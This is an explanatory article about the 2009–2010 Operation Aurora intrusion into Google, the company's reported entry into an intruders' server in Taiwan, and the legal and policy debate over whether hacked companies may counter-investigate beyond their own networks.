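# Google's response to the 2010 Operation Aurora intrusion as a precedent for private counter-investigation

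## The intrusion and what Google announced

Operation Aurora is the security firm McAfee's name for a series of intrusions into the networks of Google and other large companies in 2009. Google noticed the intruders in mid-December and ran a counter-investigation, meaning a victim's own effort to trace and identify intruders beyond its network. It reportedly got into a server in Taiwan that the intruders were using, but it has never publicly explained how. On January 12, 2010, Google announced the break-in, which it had traced to China, and said it would stop censoring its Chinese search engine. Both sides of the debate over how far a hacked company may go now cite the case as a precedent. It may soon matter to the companies that train the most capable AI models, because their model files are valuable enough to steal.

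Google has published little about the intrusion. Most of the detail comes from security firms that examined the malware and from reporters whose sources asked not to be named, and their accounts don't always agree.

### How the intruders got in

The break-in at Google started with a chat message. In *Cyberattack on Google Said to Hit Password System*, a New York Times report based on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the investigation, Markoff (2010) traced it to a single instant message sent to a Google employee in China. Nicole Perlroth, a reporter at the same newspaper, interviewed members of Google's security team for her 2021 book *This Is How They Tell Me the World Ends*. In the chapter excerpted by Literary Hub, she writes that several employees in the Beijing office clicked on a link that came with the same three words, "Go Kill Yourself". In both accounts the attack was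 spear phishing, which targets a few chosen people, while ordinary phishing goes out to thousands.

The link led to a website in Taiwan. According to *The Dragon and the Computer* (Shakarian, Shakarian and Ruef, 2013), the page used JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, and the browser then fetched a second program from Taiwan, disguised as an image file. This program opened a back door, a way into the computer that avoids the normal security checks.

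The flaw was a "zero-day", one that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Microsoft apparently already knew about it, though the companies under attack did not. According to Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast*, an Israeli researcher, Meron Sellen, had privately reported it in August 2009.

Once the back door was in place, the malware contacted an outside server. Whoever controlled that server could then view, create and change information on the employee's machine, according to McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* (2010). The connection imitated SSL, the encryption browsers ordinarily use for online banking, so monitoring software was unlikely to flag it. Dmitri Alperovitch, then McAfee's head of threat research, described the infected computer to Wired as a "beachhead" from which the intruders searched the rest of the network for login credentials and intellectual property. Zetter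 (2010) reported his analysis in *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show*, two days after Google's announcement.

A command-and-control server is a computer that intruders use to direct their malware or receive stolen data. McAfee found that the Aurora intruders had used such servers in Illinois, Texas and Taiwan. These servers are the obvious place for a victim to look, since they may hold its stolen files, files from other victims, and traces of the people in charge. But their locations are poor evidence of where those people are, because intruders prefer to work through other people's computers.

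The owner of such a computer is an intermediary, and often does not know how it is being used. One intermediary, the Texas hosting firm Rackspace, wrote on its blog that it had inadvertently played "a very small part" in the attack through a compromised server, since disabled, and that it had helped with the investigation. Few intermediaries would be easier to deal with, because Rackspace was known, was based in the same country as Google, and cooperated.

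### Four weeks in Mountain View

Perlroth began her account on a Monday afternoon in mid-December, when an alarm went off on an intern's screen at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google had just installed tripwires across its network, and they went off constantly, usually because an employee had strayed into the wrong system. Over dinner the security engineers wondered whether an insider was looking for salary records, and nobody suggested a foreign state. Overnight, colleagues in Zurich took over and concluded that Google was under attack. The next day the activity died down in the afternoon and resumed in the evening, which suggested that the intruder worked at night or lived in another time zone.

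Google called in Mandiant, a Virginia firm that specialized in cleaning up after breaches. Mandiant asked for everything, including firewall logs, web logs, emails and chats, and traced the infection back from machine to machine until it found the chat message. The investigation outgrew several conference rooms and moved to an empty building, where about 250 employees tried to establish who had broken in, what they wanted and why. Google offered $100,000 signing bonuses to recruit more security engineers. Sergey Brin, the co-founder, whose family had left the Soviet Union in the 1970s, visited regularly and made finding the culprit his personal mission. Few companies could have put that many people on a single break-in, which matters when considering Google's response as a model for others.

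It is unclear how long the intruders had been inside before they were detected. Alperovitch told Zetter that the attacks appeared to have begun on December 15, possibly earlier, and to have stopped on January 4, when the command-and-control servers went offline. He did not know who had switched them off. But Nakashima (2013), citing current and former officials, reported in the Washington Post article *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* that the intruders had been in Google's servers for at least a year before Google noticed. Markoff reported that investigators at another Silicon Valley company found signs of intrusion going back more than two years. The burst of activity that Google caught probably began on December 15, and the campaign itself probably began earlier.

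Adobe discovered its own breach on January 2, 2010. In early January, Google was already contacting activists whose email accounts someone had accessed. Google announced the intrusion publicly on January 12. Two days later, McAfee named it "Operation Aurora" after a folder called "Aurora" on an attacker's computer. The compiler had copied the folder's name into the malware.

### What they took

Google has only ever said that it lost "intellectual property". The best account of what this meant is still Markoff's, which relies on a single anonymous source. According to that account, the intruders took less than two days to steal the source code of Gaia, the system that lets people sign in once, with one password, to nearly all of Google's services. They seemed to know the names of Gaia's developers, perhaps from Moma, an internal directory of who works on what. They first tried the developers'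 own computers, then reached the team's code repository and copied the code to machines at Rackspace. Nobody could tell where it went from there.

The intruders do not appear to have taken users' passwords, but they could study the code for weaknesses that Google had missed. More alarmingly, they might have meant to plant a back door in Gaia itself and let Google install it in its own data centers. Outside experts thought this would have been very difficult, especially once Google knew of the theft. But George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, said that intruders who reached a company's code-management system could steal, change or add code unchecked, as CRN's *RSA: Aurora Hackers Targeted Google Source Code* reported. Companies had guarded the edge of the network and assumed that everything inside was safe, so they had paid less attention to the repositories themselves, as Shakarian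 and colleagues pointed out.

Any list of losses is provisional because investigators may not detect everything that was taken. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and careful intruders also remove evidence from the logs.

In its announcement, *A new approach to China* (2010), Google reported two separate findings about activists' email accounts, which many retellings conflate. The first was that the intruders on its network had apparently got into only two Gmail accounts, where they had seen only subject lines and details such as the date the account was created. The second was that outsiders were routinely reading the accounts of dozens of advocates of human rights in China, who lived in the United States, Europe and China. Those outsiders had most likely got in through phishing or malware on the users' own computers, and Google described this as independent of the attack on the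 company.

One of the advocates was Tenzin Seldon, a 20-year-old Stanford student and Tibetan activist. *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity* (Helft and Markoff, 2010) reported that David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, told her that someone in China had hacked her account. She let Google examine her laptop. Google found no malware on it but confirmed that someone had entered the account.

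### The surveillance orders

In April 2013, David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, described a different motive. He told a conference that the Aurora attackers had also targeted Microsoft, looking for accounts under lawful wiretap orders. Corbin (2013) first reported this in *'Aurora' Cyber Attackers Were Really Running Counter-Intelligence*. Aucsmith reasoned that a spy service that wants to know whether the FBI has spotted its agents can try to break into the FBI, which is presumably hard, or into the companies that receive the court orders.

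A month later Nakashima reported that the intruders at Google had reached such a database. It held years of information on surveillance orders, including thousands that judges around the country had issued to law enforcement agents seeking to monitor suspects' email. The most sensitive were classified orders from the federal court that approves surveillance of foreign spies, diplomats and suspected terrorists. Google told the FBI, but not the public, about the breach, and the FBI's director briefed President Obama.

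A months-long dispute followed over whether the FBI could see Google's technical logs. An FBI agent travelled to Mountain View to conduct a national security investigation, but Google, which had no guarantees about the investigation's scope, turned the agent away. Google was telling the public that it was working with the US authorities while deciding how much they could see. In its own assessment, the FBI found no damage to national security.

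The evidence that the intruders reached the database seems fairly solid, although Google and the FBI declined to comment and the officials spoke anonymously. The claim that they came for the database is an inference, and it had lost some support by the time Nakashima's article appeared. Microsoft disputed that the campaign had compromised its servers at all, and Aucsmith said his remarks were not meant to cite any Microsoft findings about motive. *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation* (Schwartz, 2013) repeated Aucsmith's original remarks without his later qualification, and its headline presents a suspicion as fact.

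In January 2010 the security writer Bruce Schneier asserted that the intruders had got into Gmail accounts through a system Google had built to comply with search warrants. Within weeks, Schneier (2010), *More Details on the Chinese Attack Against Google*, conceded that nobody had confirmed this. This earlier rumor differs from the account given by Nakashima's officials, who described the intruders reaching a database of orders, not using it to read people's mail.

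### "Originating from China"

Attribution means identifying who carried out an intrusion and on whose behalf. An investigator has to connect a machine to a person, and that person to whoever gave the order, usually with less evidence at each step. Every intermediary adds a point where the evidence can run out or mislead.

A fair amount of evidence links Aurora to China. VeriSign's iDefense lab concluded that the attacking addresses and the server that received stolen data belonged to a single entity made up of "agents of the Chinese state or proxies thereof". Investigators traced the attacks to computers at two Chinese schools, Shanghai Jiaotong University and the Lanxiang Vocational School. According to Shakarian and colleagues, a professor at Shanghai Jiaotong told reporters that it was quite normal for students to hack foreign networks, but that outsiders often hijacked the university's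 addresses. A malware analysis published by Sophos found an error-checking routine that was almost unknown outside Chinese-language websites, which is a clue to the programmer's background but not to who employed them. Perlroth went furthest, writing that the attacker showed the signs of a Chinese government contract group that Mandiant had met before and that the US National Security Agency tracked as "Legion Yankee".

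A leaked American diplomatic cable named a member of China's Politburo as having directed the attack. But the person behind that claim told the New York Times that, to his knowledge, the official had no role in the hacking, according to a passage quoted in The Peking Duck's *China's reaction to Google's hacking accusations*. Together, the clues make a link to the Chinese state likely, but none is public proof, and the investigators acknowledged in 2010 that somebody might have concealed the attack's true origin.

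Google's January 2010 post described an attack "originating from China" but did not name the Chinese government as the perpetrator. On January 13 the radio program Marketplace asked Drummond, who had signed the post, whether Google knew or suspected that the government was responsible. "Well, we don't know that," he answered in Marketplace's *Google reconsiders approach in China* (2010), before adding that the attack was very organized and "definitely politically motivated". Google's March 22 post, *A new approach to China: an update* (2010), used the same phrase as the January post. The company did not use stronger wording until much later. *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, Google's 2022 introduction to a documentary series, said that the company had announced a "nation-state attack" in 2010, although the original announcement had not used those words.

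Still, the original post strongly suggested that the Chinese state was involved. Google wrote that a primary goal of the attackers was to get into the accounts of Chinese human rights activists, which would interest few people outside the Chinese state. For further reading, it linked to a report by a congressional commission on China and to research on GhostNet, a China-based espionage network that had infected computers in hundreds of government organizations.

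Google announced that it was "no longer willing to continue censoring our results on Google.cn", and that it would discuss with the Chinese government whether it could run an unfiltered search engine there. That would make no sense as a response to unknown criminals who happened to live in China, but the intrusion was not the only reason Google gave. It also cited attempts over the previous year to restrict free speech on the web. Former executives told Helft and Markoff that Chinese officials had asked Google in 2008 to censor its English-language site as well, and that relations had almost collapsed. The intrusion seems to have prompted a decision that also had older causes.

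The episode is an awkward precedent because Google combined an accusation of hacking and a refusal to obey Chinese censorship rules in one announcement. It is therefore hard to tell which of the two prompted any later reaction.

In the post, Google did not mention the password system or the surveillance orders. It said its investigation had found that at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals, were targets of similar attacks, and that it was notifying them. Google did not explain how investigating its own network could have revealed the other targets. One possible explanation is that it found the evidence on the server in Taiwan that it reportedly entered.

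## What Google did to the server in Taiwan

The claim that Google got into the intruders' server appeared in print two days after the company's announcement. David Sanger and John Markoff reported in The New York Times' *After Google's Stand on China, U.S. Treads Lightly* (2010) that Google had begun a "secret counteroffensive" in December and gained access to a machine in Taiwan that it believed was the source of the attacks. On that machine, its engineers saw evidence of attacks on Google and at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, the defense contractor Northrop Grumman and the networking equipment maker Juniper Networks.

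The term "server entry" leaves open how Google gained access to the server. A "hack-back" means entering or disrupting a computer outside one's own network, without authorization, in response to an intrusion. The server entry was therefore a hack-back only if Google lacked permission, and there is less evidence that it lacked permission than that it got in at all.

### What the reporters had to go on

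The list of victims is second-hand at best, because Sanger and Markoff attributed it to a government consultant who had spoken with the investigators. They gave no separate source for their sentence about gaining access. Further down, however, they described interviews in which Google engineers gave new details of their efforts to solve the case. The engineers conceded that even "taking over the Taiwan server" could not provide airtight evidence against China.

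Those words are the reporters' paraphrase, and the engineers may have put it differently. Still, it would be odd for engineers to concede that entering the server had proved too little if Google had never entered it. This is the closest thing to a confirmation from inside Google.

It is unclear how far the engineers went once they had access. Taking over a machine means controlling it and being able to shut other people out, whereas "peering inside", the reporters' other phrase, suggests that Google only looked. The difference matters to whoever owned the machine. It is also relevant to the shutdown of the intruders' command-and-control servers on January 4, because it is unclear who switched them off, and a company in control of one of those servers might have been able to do it. But Sanger and Markoff did not connect the two events, and the intruders had good reason to shut the servers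 down themselves if they suspected that Google was watching.

According to The New York Times, Google acted before telling the government. Once its engineers saw how many companies the attacks had reached, they alerted American intelligence and law enforcement officials, then worked with them to gather evidence that the organizers were in mainland China. If that order is right, Google entered the server on its own initiative. It must have done so in the four weeks between discovering the intruders and making its announcement on January 12.

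### "Google broke in"

Almost five years later, *Google's secret NSA alliance* (Harris, 2014), an excerpt from Harris's book *@War*, quoted a former senior intelligence official familiar with Google's response. "Google broke in to the server," the official said, adding that the decision carried some legal risk. According to Harris, Google wanted concrete evidence of the theft that it could share with the US authorities, and it did not destroy what it found.

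The quotation is clear, but it comes from one unnamed official, and Harris did not explain how the official knew. The official might have heard it from Google's engineers, from colleagues in government, or from someone who had read about it in the newspaper. Harris wrote a few sentences later that it was still unclear how the investigators had gained access, so "broke in" may be a loose description by someone who knew only that Google had been inside the server.

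The remark about legal risk is a reason to take the official literally, because a company with the server owner's permission would have faced much less of that risk.

### The beacon theory

*Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a think-tank study from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, includes a short case study of Google's response. The case study relies on open sources, so it contains no new firsthand account of the server entry. According to the study, Google's leadership decided the company had the resources to track the attackers outside its own network, and the search led to a command-and-control server in Taiwan. The study adds that it remained unclear exactly how Google had traced and entered the server.

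Yet the Center then mentioned Google's "apparent use of a beaconing technology", without citing a source. A beacon is code hidden in a file. The simplest kind alerts the file's owner when someone takes the file out of its home network. A more aggressive kind sends back the internet addresses and network configurations of the computers that the stolen file passes through.

A beacon could have helped Google find the server, but it would not explain how Google got inside. A beacon in one of Google's own files also seems unlikely to have revealed attacks on 33 other companies.

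Google may not have needed a beacon to find the server, either. Its network logs should have recorded the malware's outside connections. *Aurora Response Recommendations*, by the security consultancy iSEC Partners, described the same pattern at several victims, where the malware connected to a control server that probably had a dynamic DNS address, an internet name whose owner can quickly point it at a different machine. An investigator who knew the name could look up where it currently pointed. The claim that Google used a beacon looks like a guess and should be left out unless better evidence appears.

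### One server or several

Writers usually refer to "the" server in Taiwan, but they differ on what it did. Harris wrote that the intruders sent it the data they had taken from Google. The Center called it a command-and-control server. In Literary Hub's *Unmasking the Hackers and Cyber Spies Who Breached Google*, Nicole Perlroth wrote that the website that first infected employees' computers was in Taiwan. One machine might have done all of this, or there might have been several. Kim Zetter reported for Wired that the stolen data went to "IP addresses in Taiwan", in the plural (reposted by Dissent, 2010, in *Report Details Hacks Targeting Google, Others*).

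In another account of Taiwan's role, The Washington Times (2010) reported that Google learned of the attack from a Chinese activist in New York, who complained that someone else was using his email account, and that the other user's connection led back to Taiwan. Google's security team told Perlroth that an alarm on the company's network had alerted them. Their version is more credible because they were there, although the activist's complaint may have been about a separate incident.

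What Google could have learned depends on the kind of server it entered. A server that delivers malware may keep a record of the computers that visited it, including some that the malware failed to infect, while one that receives stolen data may still hold that data. Sanger and Markoff wrote that the engineers saw evidence of the attacks' "aftermath", which fits the second kind better. If so, Google may have seen other companies' confidential files as well as its own.

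None of these accounts names the server's owner. The Washington Times called the machine that delivered the malware a "pirated" server, which suggests the intruders had taken it over from someone else. If Google entered that machine, or another like it, the owner was probably an innocent intermediary, as Rackspace was in Texas.

### An argument among network engineers

A week after the newspaper story, the Israeli security strategist Gadi Evron complained that hardly anyone was asking what Google had done. In *Google/China Reality Check Amid The Fog Of Cyberwar* (2010), a column for the website Dark Reading, he wrote that Google had "supposedly broken into a server in Taiwan". He allowed that Google might instead have worked through the Taiwanese authorities, or that somebody else might have entered the server on its behalf. Evron thought that if Google had broken in, it had acted illegally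 but was morally in the right. He wanted the company to disclose exactly what it had done.

He then put the question to the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). In *Anyone see a game changer here?*, Evron (2010) asked whether Google had hacked a Taiwanese server to investigate the breach, and added, "If so, good for them."

Valdis Kletnieks (2010) disagreed in the same thread. He asked readers to imagine owning a server that intruders had used to attack 500 sites, and then facing 500 return strikes. The owner might go home on a Friday evening and come back on Monday to find that nearly 200 of the victims had broken in.

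Damian Menscher (2010), who signed himself as a security reliability engineer at Google, replied in the same thread and accused Evron of treating incomplete information as fact. He said that reporters had hyped up "leaks from people tangential to an investigation", and that Evron was assuming Google had broken the law merely because it would not discuss an ongoing criminal investigation. Evron answered that his column had been conditional, pointing to the words "If this happened", and asked whether Menscher had any information that would end the speculation. Menscher cited the criminal investigation again and replied, "Nobody who knows anything is going to say anything," which Evron accepted as "fair enough".

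Menscher's reply neither denied the story nor confirmed it. He objected to the quality of the evidence and to the conclusion Evron seemed to draw from it, but he never wrote that Google had stayed out of the server or had entered it with permission. An engineer who knew that the story was false might have given the same answer if he had been told not to discuss the case. Taken literally, Menscher's second message even implies that he did not know what had happened.

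Menscher's complaint about the sources was partly fair. A consultant who has talked to the investigators is tangential to the investigation, but Sanger and Markoff had also interviewed Google engineers, and his description does not fit them.

### What Google's people have said since

An ongoing criminal investigation was a good reason for silence in January 2010, but it is a much weaker one many years later, and people from Google have since talked about Aurora at length.

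*Inside Google's China Misfortune* (Levy, 2011), an excerpt from the book *In the Plex*, describes the arguments among Google's executives in some detail but does not mention a server in Taiwan. It reports that policy lawyers worked alongside the security engineers, trying to decide what Google should do next. David Drummond told Levy that the more the company learned, the clearer it became that the intruders were after something.

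Perlroth's account ten years later contains more hints that Google entered the server. She interviewed Heather Adkins and Eric Grosse, who led the security team, and the engineer Morgan Marquis-Boire. She wrote that Google recruited "digital spies" from Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, and these recruits may have known how to get into foreign computers. Engineers in Zurich began to fear for their safety because they were civilians "effectively doing counterintelligence" against a well-funded opponent. But tracing an intruder through Google's own logs is also counterintelligence, and the chapter that Literary Hub published does not describe anyone entering the server.

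In 2022 Google released *Hacking Google*, a film series it advertised as the "never-before-told stories" of its security experts. The first episode is about Aurora. According to Android Authority's summary of the episode, *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022), Google's investigators pulled hard drives from all over the campus to examine them, and the company finally got rid of the intruders by forcing every employee off the network and resetting all the passwords. The summary covers only actions on Google's own premises and systems and doesn't mention Taiwan.

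This silence is weak evidence either way. Lawyers would presumably advise a company not to publicize that it had broken into a server, but they might also advise it not to discuss a legal operation that involved a foreign police force. None of these Google employees denied that the company entered the server.

### How Google might have got in

There are only a few general ways to obtain access to someone else's server, and they would make very different precedents.

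| How Google obtained access | What it would imply | How well it fits the reports |
|---|---|---|
| The owner agreed | Google did not hack back. The owner could also have preserved the evidence. | Rackspace helped with the investigation in Texas, so this is plausible, but it contradicts "broke in". |
| The hosting company let Google in | Much would depend on the host's contract with its customer, who might not have known. | It would have been quick. None of the accounts mentions it. |
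| Taiwanese police obtained the data | A state used its own powers, and Google was a complainant or adviser. | Evron raised the possibility. It is hard to reconcile with a "secret counteroffensive" by Google. |
| Somebody else entered the server for Google | Google's own staff may not have touched the machine, but the company would share responsibility if it asked for the entry. | Evron raised this too. Harris's source said that Google itself broke in. |
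| Google entered without permission | This was a hack-back, possibly against an innocent intermediary. | It is the natural reading of Harris's source and of "taking over". |

The routes can overlap. For instance, a hosting company might have pointed Google to the right machine without having the authority to grant access. The server might also have been so poorly protected that anyone who found it could read its contents. In that case "broke in" would be an exaggeration, though Google would still have lacked the owner's permission.

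Unauthorized entry is the most likely explanation. *The New York Times* and Harris both described Google acting alone and in secret, and neither mentioned help from the server's owner, its host or the police. If Google had received such help, it could easily have answered Evron's question once the criminal investigation no longer prevented it.

Google very likely saw what was on the server, and probably did so without permission, but this is an inference from two accounts, which may share a source. The method is unknown. Evron and Harris disagreed on whether unauthorized entry would have been illegal.

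### What the server showed

The server's main value was that it revealed other victims, such as Northrop Grumman, which Google could hardly have found in its own logs.

The number of victims varies from one account to the next:

- On January 12, 2010, Google announced that the attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies.
- Two days later, Sanger and Markoff reported at least 33 others.
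- In February, Zetter gave a figure of about 34 companies.
- In March, The Washington Times put it at 20 to 30 high-tech firms.
- In 2016, the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security wrote of at least 30 other companies.
- In 2022, Google repeated its original figure of at least 20 others.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. Several of them are minimums, and "at least twenty" is true if the real number is 33. Zetter's 34 may be the consultant's 33 plus Google. The Center probably rounded down. Google's figure may have covered only the companies it had confirmed by January 12, and Google probably just repeated that figure in 2022. Only the range in The Washington Times has an upper limit below 33, and the newspaper did not explain where the range came from.

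The accounts also differ on what happened to these companies. In 2010, Google wrote that they had been targeted. In 2022 it described them as "affected", and Android Authority, summarizing the film, called them "compromised". An attacker can target a company without getting in, so a list of 33 names on a server does not necessarily mean 33 successful thefts.

At the time, Adobe, Juniper and the security firm Symantec told *The New York Times* that they were investigating whether the attackers had reached them. Northrop Grumman and Yahoo declined to comment. The best figure for what Google saw on the server is therefore "at least 33 other companies", but this comes from one consultant repeating what investigators had said.

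### What it could not show

The server was much less useful for attribution. A Google executive told Sanger and Markoff that it "only took a few seconds" to determine that the attacks really came from the mainland. That is plausible, because a server can record the addresses people connect from. But as Evron pointed out in his column, criminals all over the world launched attacks through Chinese networks, so an address in China did not show that the Chinese state was involved.

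Google's engineers also argued that no private group could have managed a campaign so broad and well organized. They had learned how broad it was from the server. But this argument would apply to any capable government, so blaming Beijing requires some further reason, such as the attackers' interest in Tibetan activists. James Lewis, a former White House consultant on cybersecurity, relied on that interest. He was sure that China had been caught, but he did not think the evidence would hold up in court. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, told Newsweek that he had no clear evidence and invited readers to draw their own conclusions, according to Evron.

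Google's investigators also could not tell from the server whether the attackers wanted to gain a commercial advantage, plant spyware, read the email of Chinese dissidents and American experts on China, or do all of these.

In March 2010 an Obama administration official told The Washington Times that the U.S. government could link the attack to Chinese government organs "with some confidence". The official would not explain how, to avoid making future attacks harder to identify. Google's engineers had already conceded that the server was not enough to prove such a link, so the U.S. government's confidence probably rested at least partly on its own intelligence.

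## The case for treating Google's response as a model

Some lawyers and policy writers hold Google up as an example mainly because it discovered other victims. They think that if US law forbids a company to enter an intruder's server to find other victims, Congress should change the law.

Glosson (2015) argued in *Active Defense* that a company's own security staff know its network and can spot odd behavior more easily than outside investigators. They can also follow intruders who are still connected and who may be impossible to identify later. The police have too few people to pursue most cases, which Glosson, quoting the lawyer Stewart Baker, called "the cyber equivalent of stolen-bicycle paperwork".

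*Proposing a Self-Help Privilege for Victims of Cyber Attacks* (Huang, 2014), a student article in a law review, also argued that officials with the sole power to authorize a response would probably use it too rarely, because the victim bears the loss if nobody responds. The federal government already expected companies to protect their own networks, which apparently surprised Google. Huang quoted a former White House official's story that Google called in the National Security Agency after the intrusion and complained that the agency was supposed to protect it, and that the agency's staff "could not believe how naive the Google guys had been".

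Huang's best argument is that officials cannot tell whether an intrusion matters to the country until somebody has investigated it. In December 2009 Google knew of a break-in at one company. It apparently had to enter the server before it could tell the government about a much larger campaign, whose targets included a defense contractor. If Google had needed permission first, officials would have had to decide when they knew least. Huang thought deputizing companies case by case would have the same problem.

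This fits what the reporters described, but it assumes there was no other way to learn of the other victims. The server's owner or the Taiwanese police might have supplied the same evidence, perhaps more slowly. Some victims may also have been finding out for themselves. Adobe discovered its breach ten days before Google's announcement, although Google might have alerted it.

### Sharing the findings

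A company that breaks the law to learn something has a good reason to keep quiet about it. Huang and Glosson both thought that legal uncertainty was keeping useful findings from the government and from other security teams. A clear legal right to investigate would remove that reason, and Huang would also have made disclosure to the government a condition of the right.

Google is an odd example of this problem, because it shared its findings with the authorities and the other companies without any such protection. In its 2016 study, the Center for Cyber and Homeland Security called this unprecedented. Glosson credited the sharing with starting a partnership between Google and the government to improve attribution.

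Google did not disclose how it got in. Legal risk may well explain this secrecy, which prevents other security teams from learning from the method. But Google still warned other companies. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that companies need a new legal right before they will warn each other, though a company with fewer connections in Washington might have been more cautious.

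### Huang's self-help privilege

Huang took the limits of his proposal from the much older law of nuisance. A nuisance is something that interferes with a person's use of their property, such as a neighbor's overhanging branches. The usual remedy is to sue, but the owner may sometimes deal with the nuisance without going to court if the matter is urgent, they do no more than necessary, they keep the peace, and they act before there has been time for a lawsuit.

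Judges have applied these limits strictly. In one case that Huang cited, a landowner could cut intruding branches and roots but went too far by felling whole trees. In another, a landowner who destroyed a leaking sewage line lost the rule's protection because more than a year had passed since the first leak.

American courts have not treated hacking as a nuisance, and Huang did not rely on them to start. He wanted Congress to write a similar privilege into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorized access to computers, which he thought Google had probably violated. A victim could enter someone else's computer on four conditions:

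1. The entry is necessary and proportional to the threat.
2. The attack is ongoing or repeated.
3. The victim notifies the government and gives a good-faith justification.
4. The victim accepts strict liability for damage to third parties, which means paying even if it was careful. It is also liable for any unnecessary damage that it negligently causes to the attacker.

Huang added the notification rule to the nuisance model so that officials could step in if a company was about to harm foreign relations or national security. He also thought the notices would help injured owners obtain evidence. The privilege would override state law, because all fifty states have their own anti-hacking statutes.

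Huang wrote that Google's response had met all of his requirements. The theft of the password system's source code was an emergency, and a co-founder had offered jobs to more than 100 security specialists to deal with it. Google had copied only the information it needed from the server, shared the results with the government, and briefed the Secretary of State.

Huang's verdict on Google's restraint is too generous. It relies on a newspaper article by David Sanger and John Markoff, which left it unclear how far Google's engineers went. Google may have done no more than necessary, but nobody outside the company can check.

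The evidence on notification is less favorable to Google. In a footnote, Huang admitted that it was unclear whether Google told the government before or after entering the server. He assumed that Google would have obeyed a notice rule, given its "candor and cooperation". But earlier in the article he relied on the newspaper's account, in which Google acted first and reported afterwards. Google's cooperation was also incomplete, since it reportedly turned away an FBI agent. A short notice before the entry would have served Huang's purposes without making Google wait for approval, but Google seems not to have sent one.

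The privilege also doesn't match the main reason for admiring Google. Landowners remove a nuisance to protect their own land. Google's entry into the server was valuable to the public because it revealed that other companies had been targeted, and Google did not obviously need that information to clean up its own network.

Huang expected his privilege to cover "access but not damage in most cases", but it would have allowed some things Google is not known to have done, such as security teams installing updates on ordinary people's infected computers without their knowledge. Even if Google only read data, its experience doesn't show how risky it is to change software on thousands of strangers' machines.

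Glosson criticized Huang for not distinguishing among tactics, and proposed a rule that depends on whose computer the victim company enters. On the attacker's network, the company could disable machines and delete files, and its response would not have to be proportional. On an intermediary's computer, it could only look around, and only if the attacker was routing traffic through the machine at the time and getting the owner's help was impracticable.

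A company that broke these limits or entered the wrong network would have to pay. Glosson compared such mistakes to car accidents. Drivers cannot negotiate in advance with the strangers they might hit, so the law makes the driver at fault pay afterwards.

Google may not have qualified under Glosson's rule, since none of the reporters wrote whether it had first sought the server owner's help.

### Where the server entry falls on the Center's scale

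The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security was more cautious than Huang or Glosson. It wanted to move past a debate between people who thought the law rightly prohibited active defense and people who wanted to give companies more freedom. It used "active defense" to mean measures between passive protection and attack, and ranked them by impact and risk.

| Position on the scale | Examples | The Center's view |
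|---|---|---|
| Passive defense | Firewalls, antivirus software | Necessary, but too weak against the best attackers |
| Active defense, lower risk | Sharing information about threats, decoy systems, hunting for intruders on one's own network | Relatively safe |
| Active defense, medium risk | Beacons, gathering intelligence on criminal marketplaces | Riskier, because these measures generally reach outside the company's network |
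| Active defense, higher risk | Shutting down networks of hijacked computers, encrypting stolen files on a third party's machine, "rescue missions" to recover stolen data | Only in close cooperation with the government, and rescue missions are inadvisable even then |
| Offense | Hacking back | Off limits to companies, except in limited cases with a government or under its authority |

The Center advised against rescue missions because a capable intruder will probably have made hidden copies of the stolen files or moved them offline before the victim arrives. That objection does not apply to Google, which reportedly wanted evidence of the theft and did not try to get its source code back.

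The scale has no separate category for reading data on someone else's server. Elsewhere in the study, the Center classed unauthorized access to protected information as offensive, including hacking back to learn about an attacker's tools and intentions. By that definition, entering a server without authorization is offensive, and the Center would mostly leave offense to governments. Yet it introduced Google's response as one of two examples of companies using active defense "legally and effectively", before conceding that Google might have violated the CFAA.

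The confusion may come from the theory that Google traced its stolen files with a beacon. If Google had done only that, its response would have belonged in the middle of the scale, but a beacon would not explain the server entry. The Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* more usefully separates attacks from techniques for identifying an intruder, some of which involve entering the intruder's network without altering anything. It treats these techniques as legally problematic but less aggressive than attacks.

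Another of the Center's rules is that a company should identify the hostile actor "with near certainty", using several credible methods, before taking any defensive measure. This rule would have kept Google out of the server, because Google reportedly went in to find out who the intruders were and so could hardly have known beforehand.

Nuala O'Connor, one of the study's co-chairs, objected to using Google as an example. In an appendix, she wrote that Google had probably gained unauthorized access to computers in Taiwan, which she called "serious conduct" with implications for national security and foreign law. She thought unauthorized access should remain illegal, even for a company that means no harm.

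### One capable company or a general rule

The Center concluded from Google's case that attribution is possible and that a private company can be a useful partner to the government. The claim about partnership is well supported, because Google brought the authorities a list of victims. The claim about attribution needs qualifying, since Google's own engineers conceded that they could not prove from the server who was behind the attacks.

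The Center also warned that few companies could support a response like Google's. The companies that had tried active defense were mainly "titans" such as Google and Facebook, with many connections in government. The Center expected prosecutors to feel more pressure to bring charges as other companies joined in.

The Center also thought it mattered that Google's actions had no identifiable victim. If a company had damaged the network of a known business with interests in America or Asia, the Center thought, a prosecution or lawsuit would probably have followed. But the lack of an identifiable victim is a poor basis for a model, because a company can't be sure before it enters a server who owns it or what might break, and an owner who never learns of the entry can't complain. To address this, Glosson suggested requiring companies to identify themselves after an operation so that wrongly targeted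 owners could sue.

Glosson was more optimistic, arguing that so far there were good examples of active defense working and none of the harm its critics feared. Google was his leading example. In another, Facebook took control of a criminal gang's main server, copied the evidence and shut the server down. In a third, the company hosting the World Trade Organization's website sent a flood of hostile traffic back to its source.

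The three acts are quite different, and only Google's was reportedly limited to gathering information. Three successes are also weak evidence that failures are rare. Glosson himself thought that legal uncertainty discouraged companies from sharing what they had found, and a company that had entered the wrong server would have even more reason to say nothing.

If Google only read data and then warned the other victims, that is a good argument for leniency towards Google. It is a much weaker argument for a general right to counter-investigate, which would also cover companies that are less skilled, less careful or wrong about whose server they have found. These companies would have to decide whether to enter a server before knowing if they would find 33 victims or a small business's accounts. Strict liability would deter some of them, but it works badly if the server's owner never notices the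 entry.

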